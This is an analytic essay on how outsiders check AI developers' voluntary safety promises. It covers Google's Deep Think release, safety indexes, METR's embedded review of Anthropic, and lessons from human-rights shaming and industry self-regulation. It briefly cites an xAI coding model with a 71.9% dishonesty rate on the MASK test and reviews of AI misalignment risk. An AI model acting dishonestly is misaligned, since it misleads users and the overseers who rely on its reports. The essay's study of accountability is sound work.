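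The clause at issue, from Google's Frontier Safety Framework, commits the company to run evaluations whenever a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Anyone checking a release against such a clause should save a copy at once, because companies replace their texts. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework. Version 3.0 applied when the upgrade came out on 12 February, and version 3.1 replaced it on 17 April, so a reader who judged the February release by the text online in May would have used the wrong version.

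Outsiders next had to collect the facts about the release, and Google had advertised the most important one. The technology news site IT Brief UK reported that Google put the new Deep Think at 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that Google had evaluated for safety, had scored 31.1%. The previous version of Deep Think would have been a fairer baseline than Gemini 3 Pro, but in the replies that Gallagher reports, Google never argued that the improvement was too small to count.

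The group then asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations therefore applied. This answer was consistent with Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which described Deep Think as an optional setting of that model. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had done additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

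A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it called its most advanced model for complex tasks in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model since the upgrade. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited its tests of the old one. The Midas Project published its analysis on Watchtower.

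The inference is plausible, but it relies on timing. The clause, as Gallagher quotes it, is also about running evaluations, and she had asked about publishing them. Google may have kept its promise if it ran the right tests before launch, but outsiders can't tell because the spokesperson didn't say what Google had tested or when. The group showed that the public record was missing and gave good reason to suspect a breach, which is about as much as an outsider can do with a clause of this kind.

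Other clauses are easier to check, and some require no technical judgement. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson had told the magazine on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but a week later Google still hadn't published it.

Numerical limits also help outsiders compare practice with the promise, but a company can still dispute which models a limit covers. A week after xAI adopted its 50% limit on dishonesty, it released a coding model with a 71.9% dishonesty rate on the MASK test. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

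### The main monitors

The Midas Project documents violations case by case. Its findings are specific enough for a sceptical reader to retrace, but a list of violations is a poor way to compare companies. It leaves out the promises that companies kept, and a developer that makes many precise promises has more to break than one that makes a few vague ones.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, grades the promises themselves. For SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The four groups of criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and who is responsible. SaferAI checks, for example, whether a company has turned its general tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds that trigger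 specific responses. A company could score well and then ignore its framework, but the ratings still help campaigners by showing which frameworks are precise enough for anyone to catch a breach.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, tries to grade practice as well. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from system cards, company policies, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. They then arranged the material into grading sheets for seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager.

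Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades to get a mark for each domain, then averaged the six domain marks to get a company's overall score. On its scale, an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0 and a D 1.0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Answered survey |
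|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D | No |
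| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- | No |

A small difference in score can change a letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute listed the grade as a C in its results table but a C+ in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. A headline saying that OpenAI had slipped from a C+ to a C would be accurate but wouldn't show how small the difference is.

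The institute is also an advocate. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Two indicators out of 37 are too few to explain the ranking, but a company that scores badly will cite them in its defence.

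For the safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own panel did the grading. If both organisations find a framework weak, their agreement therefore counts for less than two independent findings would.

### Scoring companies on what they disclose

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had announced in 2023. It used a detailed rubric and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

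Wang and her colleagues gave a zero to companies that hadn't told the public how they guarded their weights. A company with a zero may still have guarded them, and it may have had good reasons for not saying how, since a full description would help a thief. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index didn't grade companies on the security of their weights, because they so rarely disclose anything about it. It looked instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. Under either approach, the public still doesn't know how safe the weights are.

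The newer grades and the older percentages can't be combined into a trend, because the questions and the list of companies have changed. The newer grades also cover promises to pause development, which the White House rubric didn't cover because the 2023 pledge contained none. The 2026 panel's sharpest complaint was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such promises.

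Disclosure can help or hurt a company's reputation, because it gives graders more to credit and critics more to attack. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report, must assume official reports are truthful, and struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely says little about them.

The index's results offer only partial evidence that it rewards openness. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, but Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. Companies with serious safety teams are also probably more likely to have someone available to fill in a long safety questionnaire.

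Comparing domains is more informative. Outsiders supply much of the evidence on current harms, because four of the nine indicators are benchmarks that researchers can run on a company's models and others draw on reported incidents. In that domain, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In risk assessment, where graders depend mostly on what a company publishes about its own tests for dangerous capabilities, both Chinese companies got an F and the two American ones a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud may hardly test for such dangers, or they may test and not publish the results, but the grade would be the same either way. Unlike the two Chinese companies, Meta did worse on current harms (D-) than on risk assessment (D+).

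Disclosure affects the ranking mainly by determining what graders can see in the other domains, and less through the credit companies get directly for openness. Information sharing is the best domain for each of the top three companies, but leaving it out and averaging the other five letter grades lowers each company's score by only about 0.15 points or less and keeps the top four in the same order.

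Disclosure also attracts criticism. Only OpenAI explained how its external testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use. In response, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. The institute couldn't make such a specific recommendation to the eight companies that hadn't explained their practice.

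Anthropic had a similar experience after it disclosed a lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A developer that published no comparable report could have had the same lapse without anyone outside finding out.

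Companies therefore face mixed incentives. Anthropic finished first in the index even though the panel criticised it at length, so graders seem on balance to reward candour. But candour often leads to bad headlines, so a communications department that cares more about next week's coverage than about a grade in July has a reason to publish less.

Models that a company uses only internally are even harder to monitor. Checks like the one on Deep Think begin with a release, which gives outsiders a date, a set of advertised scores and usually a system card. An internal model may have none of these, and the public cannot test it. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, which it called Model 2 and had no plans to ship. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic's policy requires Risk Reports to cover some internal models. At a company without such a rule, they might learn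 of an internal model only if an employee came forward.

### Agreement among graders and credit for paperwork

Outsiders cannot calculate how far the Future of Life Institute's seven experts agreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone gave a C, or that some gave a B and others a D. Publishing the spread of grades for each domain, without names, would show how far the experts agreed and still let them grade candidly.

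The written comments suggest that the reviewers disagreed at least sometimes. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that no one had reported retaliation there. Z.ai got an F for governance with no reported incident, while Alibaba Cloud got a slightly higher grade, a D-, despite a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower. Other indicators in the domain may explain the difference, but readers can't see how the reviewers weighed them.

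Reviewers also seem to have meant different things by independent scrutiny. One wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". By then METR, a non-profit evaluator, had reviewed one section of the company's February Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) published its judgement that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. The comment may be strictly right, since a review of one section is not an audit, but a grader who counted METR's work as outside scrutiny would have given a different mark.

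Monitors differ in how much they reward paperwork. SaferAI's ratings reward it by design, since they grade the documents themselves. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave documents less credit. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework and got a D- in that domain, helped by their safety teams and by general commitments they had signed, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". xAI has published a framework with numerical limits but scored only slightly higher, a D, because nothing in the framework connects a breach of those limits to a decision about release.

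The experts also lowered grades when a company's conduct contradicted its policy. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but lowered its grade because the company had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement. They could do this because the conduct had become public. When conduct isn't public, graders can judge only the paperwork, and the institute admits that it may undervalue things like safety culture that leave few documents.

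### METR's access to Anthropic

One remedy for outsiders seeing only what a company publishes is to give some of them access to internal information. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early talks with others.

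Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort behind METR's first assessment at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

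Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can, however, remove any non-public information from what METR publishes. METR may disclose any such removal and say whether its findings depend heavily on the missing material. In its heavily redacted November assessment, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

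The older terms gave Anthropic more formal control. For Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could redact any part of the review or block its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report. The team with deeper access saw more that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors, so more of what it learned was open to redaction. The public may therefore learn much less than the evaluators do, even when nobody can block publication.

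Still, the access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that no outsider could have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

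The distinction matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends on a doubling in the rate of progress. The company's public sentence was defensible as a summary of its best estimate, but a reader would have thought the company was well short of a threshold that it privately thought it might have crossed. Comparing the two versions required only permission to read both.

METR's own estimate of a related quantity was no more precise. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

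Some critics think the arrangement is worth very little. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw over conflicts of interest.

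The objection about closeness is serious, but METR's record counts against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. It found the February report's argument inadequate, and in November it published both its criticism of the August wording and the extent of Anthropic's redactions. METR is funded by donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any conflicts it cannot avoid. This doesn't make it independent in the sense expected of an auditor, but it lets readers judge the ties for themselves, which they can't do when an evaluator doesn't disclose them.

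The objection about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisors away, because their powers come from the law, but METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could withdraw.

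## When public exposure changes behaviour: evidence from states and other industries

Proving that a developer broke a promise changes its behaviour only if the company stands to lose something from the exposure. Researchers have studied what governments, chemical manufacturers and clothing brands lost when they were exposed, and whether they changed their behaviour as a result.

### A simple model

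Suppose that a company cares only about money. It will close a gap between its promise and its practice when

C < p × L

Here C is the cost of closing the gap, p is the probability that exposure reaches an audience that matters to the company, and L is the loss the company would then suffer.

In an invented example, a developer hasn't published a safety report that it promised. There is an even chance that the right people will find out (p = 0.5), and if they do, the company will lose $40 million in business and goodwill (L). The expected loss is therefore $20 million. Finishing the report would cost only $1 million, so the company should publish it, even if the chance of exposure were only 3%.

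Now suppose that the company has promised to delay a model until its safeguards are ready, and that the delay would cost $500 million. With the same p and L, the company does better by breaking the promise. That would be true even if exposure were certain, because the company would lose at most $40 million. If the chance of exposure were 50%, critics would have to threaten a loss of more than $1 billion to make keeping the promise the better choice.

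The model leaves out managers' consciences, which sometimes matter. It also allows only two responses, closing the gap or leaving it open, but a company might instead rewrite the promise or do something cheap to soften the criticism. If a $2 million gesture halved the potential loss, saving $10 million on average, the company would make the gesture and release its AI model on schedule.

Critics can raise the chance of exposure (p) by investigating and publicising, but the resulting loss (L) depends on how other people react. For a government, the loss may come from abroad. Murdie and Peksen (2013), in *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, found that the work of human rights organisations made other states more likely to impose sanctions on repressive governments. The information these groups produced seemed to matter more than the help they gave to local activists.

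### Criticism of governments

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was what she called the first global statistical analysis of naming and shaming, covering 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She counted three kinds of public criticism: Amnesty International's press releases and background reports, articles on human rights in *Newsweek* and *The Economist*, and resolutions of the UN Commission on Human Rights. She looked at each government's conduct a year later, allowing for its past record, wealth, population, political system and involvement in war.

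She measured political terror (killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment) separately from abuses of political rights, such as interference with elections. Criticism didn't generally reduce terror, and some kinds of terror rose slightly. For each additional source of criticism, torture was 0.047 points higher the next year on a scale from 0 to 2, and disappearances were 0.029 points higher.

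Hafner-Burton concluded that criticised governments often improve political rights, but her evidence for this is weaker than her evidence that terror did not fall. In her basic models, the estimates mostly pointed towards improvement but were too small to distinguish from chance. They were statistically significant in some other versions, including one that estimated effects three years later.

She offered two explanations for the difference. Some governments can change a law more easily than they can control their police, prison guards or armed groups. Others make an easy reform to satisfy foreign critics and use terror to cancel out its effect. Nigeria had governments of both kinds. In the mid-1990s, human rights groups, Western magazines and the UN all condemned General Sani Abacha's government, which jailed its critics and hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa. Abacha held local elections while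 his forces terrorised citizens to keep them from voting. He also issued a book and a video blaming foreign propaganda for Nigeria's image. Olusegun Obasanjo, who became president after Abacha's death, opened investigations into past abuses and dismissed some senior officers, but he couldn't stop ethnic and local fighting that killed almost 1,000 people within a few months.

Abacha's case is the more useful warning for anyone putting pressure on an AI developer, because his elections worked like the $2 million gesture in the model.

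These findings don't prove that criticism causes terror. A government might have tortured even more people without the criticism. Critics also choose their targets. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for terror, but only three of them were among the ten that Amnesty criticised most. Hafner-Burton tried to correct for this with factors that predict criticism but shouldn't otherwise affect repression, such as how often a country failed to vote in the UN General Assembly. These factors predicted criticism too weakly to establish whether it affects terror, and she advised particular caution about that result.

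In *Shaming and Blaming*, Murdie and Davis (2012) asked whether criticism works better when others join in. They used Reuters news reports coded by who did what to whom. One entry records a demand by Human Rights Watch to the Macedonian government on 1 November 2001. They combined these events with ratings of governments' conduct for about 130 states between 1992 and 2004.

In *Shaming and blaming*, published by OpenGlobalRights, researchers summarise their finding that criticism by human rights organisations alone did not improve a government's record. It helped where many such organisations also worked inside the country, or where other states, international bodies or individuals abroad also criticised the government. Pressure from abroad had the largest effect, making improvement substantially more likely even in countries with no human rights organisations of their own.

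This fits the Helsinki record, in which dissidents needed foreign governments to take up their reports. In the model's terms, the organisations raised p, and the third parties supplied much of L. But foreign governments may prefer to use their influence where they expect a concession. If so, some of the improvement that seems to follow from their pressure would have happened anyway.

### Conflicts between the studies

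Franklin (2008), in *Shame on You*, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Hafner-Burton. He examined 873 challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995, and found that governments used less repression against later challenges after facing human rights criticism. Hafner-Burton's regional results, by contrast, show more terror after criticism in the Americas, though fewer abuses of political rights. Franklin looked at how a government responded to later challenges, while Hafner-Burton used annual scores for whole countries. Both findings could hold if a government restrained its riot police but still tortured prisoners.

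Researchers also disagree about which governments respond. In Hafner-Burton's data, democracies behaved no better after criticism than other states. Hendrix and Wong (2012), in *When Is the Pen Truly Mighty?*, found autocracies more sensitive to international criticism. They argued that citizens of a democracy already hear about abuses from opposition parties and a fairly free press, so foreign critics tell them little new. If they are right, an exposé should have the most effect where the audience knew least beforehand. Campaigners would then have reason to value evidence from inside a developer over another complaint about a missing document that everyone has noticed.

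Murdie and Peksen (2015), in *Women's rights INGO shaming and the government respect for women's rights*, found that criticism by women's rights organisations improved women's economic and social rights but had no discernible effect on their political rights. They suggested that governments concede the rights that don't threaten their hold on power.

The model's C explains this, but a little too conveniently. Hafner-Burton found more improvement in political rights and argued that governments gave up little by granting them. Murdie and Peksen found no change in women's political rights, which they attributed to governments seeing those rights as a threat. Both explanations may be correct, since a government can hold a local election without sharing power. But if researchers estimate C only after seeing what governments conceded, no result can count against the theory. A proper test would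 estimate C beforehand, which should be easier for companies because they keep accounts.

Criticism can also backfire because of who makes it. In 2014 Senator Ted Cruz proposed renaming the Chinese embassy's street in Washington after the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and some people in China responded by calling for the American embassy's street in Beijing to become Snowden Street. An essay in Public Seminar that recounts the episode argues that the effect of shaming depends on the relationship between the critic and the target. Snyder (2019) reviewed the subject and judged the findings mixed and the theory behind shaming even shakier. That seems a fair verdict on public criticism alone, but the case for criticism that recruits a stronger party is better.

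### Treaties without compliance

Accountability politics relies on promises, so it ought to work especially well against governments that have signed human rights treaties. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) examined what happened after governments signed, following 153 states from 1976 to 1999. It counted how many of six main UN human rights treaties each state had ratified and graded each state's repression on a five-point scale.

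States that had ratified more human rights treaties didn't treat their people better. In most versions of the analysis they treated them slightly worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for changes affecting all countries in a given year. Guatemala, for example, had ratified all six treaties by 1992, but its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

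Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued that governments ratify human rights treaties because they gain approval and risk little, since the treaties have no means of enforcement. Ratification may even make it harder for others to press a government for more. They also found that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations had better human rights records. They called this combination a "paradox of empty promises", because governments that sign without intending to comply help establish a standard that activists can then use.

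The evidence that citizens' membership in international organisations reduces repression is indirect. Citizens join these organisations more easily in open societies, whose governments tend to repress less anyway. The researchers controlled for democracy and wealth, but those controls may not capture all of the difference between open and closed societies.

Hafner-Burton's later study tested more directly whether a signed promise helps critics change a government's behaviour. Criticism did not do more good where the government had ratified a relevant treaty. Criticised countries that had ratified the Convention Against Torture were more likely than others to kill more of their citizens afterwards.

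This fits poorly with accountability politics, though the test was rough. Her figures counted how much criticism a country received, without separating reports that quoted a treaty from reports that only described an atrocity. They also can't show whether a precise promise works better than a vague one. But they are evidence against the assumption that signing a treaty makes a government easier to shame. The 2005 study suggests that activists' pressure can reach governments that never signed, so a developer may not escape criticism by having no safety framework.

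### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a closer comparison with AI developers. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the American public with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careless firm could damage the reputation of careful ones. In October 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

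Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much. Each company set its own targets, and a programme to use less office paper could count towards them. Every year, each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

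King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They had unusually good data, because American factories must report their toxic emissions to a public register. Their sample ran from 1987 to 1996 and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect given its size and industry.

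Large and well-known companies, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad name, were more likely to belong. Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in some of their models members improved more slowly.

The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain than the finding that membership brought no benefit. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which can detect an effect only from companies that joined or left. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than their rivals at the start.

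King and Lenox thought that membership of an industry programme could create a "smoke screen". When every company belongs, outsiders find it harder to tell a serious member from one that joined for protection. After an accident, a member can cite its participation as evidence that it took care. Safety frameworks carry the same danger when audiences give a developer credit for having one without reading it.

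The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half in those years. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. The improvement sped up after 1990, but among companies that hadn't joined the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to them.

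The nuclear industry did better with a similar arrangement. An industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected American reactors. Joseph Rees, whom King and Lenox cite, studied the institute and judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could turn to a government regulator. It twice showed the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge each company.

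In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King recounts that the chemical industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, but eventually changed its programme's leadership, introduced third-party verification and set up a system for disciplining members. Citing a federal government report, he says the study played a direct role in these changes. The study was itself a form of exposure, and it seems to have changed the programme's rules.

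King and his colleagues later found that members had become more likely to use environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. They also found evidence that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. The first result suggests that the reforms worked, but the second is harder to interpret, because a programme that successfully hid poor performance would also calm the public.

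Outsiders would struggle to repeat King and Lenox's study with AI developers. King and Lenox could check companies' claims against emissions data that the law required the companies to report in a standard form. No comparable register shows how many promised safety tests each developer ran, or how well it ran them.

### Anti-sweatshop campaigns

Clothing companies had more to fear from the public than most chemical manufacturers, since shoppers could buy another brand. In the 1990s, unions, students, churches and human rights groups accused American brands of selling clothes made by underpaid and mistreated workers. The sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child studied how these accusations affected American companies between 1993 and 2000. They followed the same firms over time and used event studies, which compare a share's return around a piece of news with the return investors would have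 expected without it.

According to a summary in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *How does "naming and shaming" by Social Movements influence corporations?* (2014), naming-and-shaming campaigns reduced sales only at certain types of firm, and also affected share prices and specialist ratings of corporate responsibility. Companies with good reputations lost a little standing, but the business world's ranking of companies stayed much the same.

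In a set of slides, Sarah Soule of Stanford University (2021) reports that sales fell by 4.7% and share returns were 1.5% lower than expected during the campaigns. For protests by many different movements between 1962 and 1990, the shortfall in returns was 1.03%. Some companies lost far more. Woolworth's estimated that its profits fell by half during the 1960 sit-ins against segregation, and Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over its closure of a factory in Honduras.

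These figures give a rough idea of how large L can be. For a company worth $10 billion, a 1.5% fall in value is $150 million. For a $500 billion AI developer, it would be $7.5 billion. Even with only a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $750 million, more than the invented $500 million cost of delaying a model. But there is little reason to expect the same percentage fall at an AI developer. A shopper can easily buy a different shirt, while a business that has built its software around one developer's models may find switching expensive. Some investors might also welcome news that a developer had released a model early.

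Activists had also picked companies they could hurt. Bartley and Child compared 151 large clothing, textile and footwear firms to see which drew protests. Bartley says in Ohio State University's *Study finds why some firms are named and shamed by activists* that nearly all large clothing firms could have faced credible accusations, but activists named only a few. They tended to choose large companies with well-known brands and good reputations.

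Activists campaigned against Liz Claiborne over its suppliers but left Tultex alone, even though Tultex, a sportswear maker, relied heavily on foreign contractors. One of those contractors ran a dark and cramped factory in Mexico, with pay and hours much like those at a nearby plant that made jeans for Liz Claiborne. Losses at the companies that activists targeted are therefore weak evidence of what a campaign would cost a company that the public had barely heard of. For the same reason, an AI developer known for safety could be a more attractive target than a careless rival with less of a reputation to lose.

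In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse examined whether campaigns in Indonesia benefited workers. They compared wages at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the regions and sectors that activists had targeted, before and after the campaigns began. Real wages rose substantially at the targeted firms. Investment and profits fell, and smaller plants became more likely to close, but they found no significant effect on employment.

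This is some of the best evidence that publicity can change behaviour, the last of Keck and Sikkink's stages. But activists weren't the only source of pressure on wages. *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, an earlier version of the research, says direct pressure from the US government helped double Indonesia's minimum wage. It attributes a 50% rise in real wages to the minimum wage and the campaigns together.

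A victory may also be temporary. Phillips-Van Heusen, an American shirt maker, was an inviting target because its chief executive cultivated a reputation for responsibility and sat on the board of Human Rights Watch. Activists helped workers at its factory in Guatemala organise a union, but the company closed the factory in 1999.

### Cage-free eggs and the AI race

Some advocates propose animal welfare campaigns as a model for AI. Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the work, estimates that campaigners won about 3,000 new corporate policies on the treatment of farm animals over about a decade. Many were pledges to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Between 2015 and 2018, campaigners obtained these pledges from almost all the largest retailers, fast food chains and catering companies in the United States and Europe.

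Bollard reported that 88% of companies whose deadlines had passed had kept their pledges to go cage-free. Even allowing for his interest in the campaigns' success, that is much better than the record of governments that signed human rights treaties.

Some groups in the campaigns worked with companies and advised them on improvements, while others used petitions, protests and bad publicity against companies that refused. The campaigns also made specific demands. Outsiders can tell whether a company has kept a promise to follow a named cage-free standard, but a company that says only that it is "committed to animal welfare" can defend almost any conduct.

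Campaigners have sometimes sought commitments from companies before knowing exactly what those commitments should require. For example, they wanted chicken producers to use slower-growing breeds but didn't know which were best, so they asked companies to commit to whichever breeds a named certifier approved after further research. AI developers could similarly promise to run whatever safety tests an independent body approves. The body would need enough expertise and independence for both sides to accept its choices, and the developer would have to give up some control over what its promise requires.

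A former campaigner at The Humane League, an animal welfare group, doubted that the approach would transfer. In the campaigner's experience, a company gives in when it expects fighting the campaign to cost at least as much as meeting the demand, which is close to the C and p × L model. Cage-free eggs cost somewhat more than ordinary ones, but eggs are only one ingredient, and a company can estimate the extra cost before deciding. A moderate-sized campaign could therefore cost a food company more than changing suppliers.

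An AI developer that delays a model may lose customers, staff and investment to a rival, and may never regain its position. If a company expects the leader in AI to make enormous profits, it may see no clear limit to what it could lose by falling behind. The former campaigner pointed to Google's alarm when Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, even though Google had more than 90% of the search market. A consumer boycott would have to be extraordinarily large to outweigh the fear of losing to a rival.

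But the race also makes developers more vulnerable. If a delay of a few months hurts a developer that much, so does anything else that slows it down, such as a dispute that distracts its researchers or a scandal that sends a large customer to a rival. This reply made the former campaigner less certain of the objection. Competition can raise both L and C, and nobody has measured which rises more.

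The objection applies most strongly to promises to delay or stop. It applies little to promises to publish a report on time, log changes to a policy or let an outside reviewer read a document, because keeping most of these would hurt a developer far less than falling behind its competitors.

### Conditions for success

The cases differ in many ways, but two conditions recur in the successful ones: the target could comply without giving up too much, and somebody could impose serious consequences if it refused.

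| Case | Cost of complying | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that faced criticism from human rights groups alone | High for rulers who depend on repression | Mostly embarrassment | No general improvement |
| Governments that also faced pressure from abroad | High for rulers who depend on repression | Loss of standing, sometimes sanctions | Better records on average |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Low, because companies set their own targets | Almost nothing | Members improved no faster than non-members |
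| Indonesian factories | Higher wages and lower profits | Activist campaigns, alongside US government pressure | Large wage increases |
| Cage-free eggs | A moderate increase in the price of one ingredient | Protests and bad publicity | Most companies with a deadline complied |

Responsible Care suggests that even promises that are inexpensive to keep need enforcement. Its members could have met its loose requirements at little expense, but they had almost nothing to fear if they didn't try. The cage-free campaigns show that the threat need not come from a court or a regulator. Publicity was enough when a company sold to the public, the demand was clear, and refusing cost more than agreeing.

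Impartial checking also seems to matter, and King lists it with penalties among the features of successful industry programmes. But industries often introduce the two together, as the chemical companies did, so we can't tell from the evidence how much either would help alone. In the human rights studies, too, the governments that attracted the most foreign pressure may have differed from the rest in ways nobody measured.

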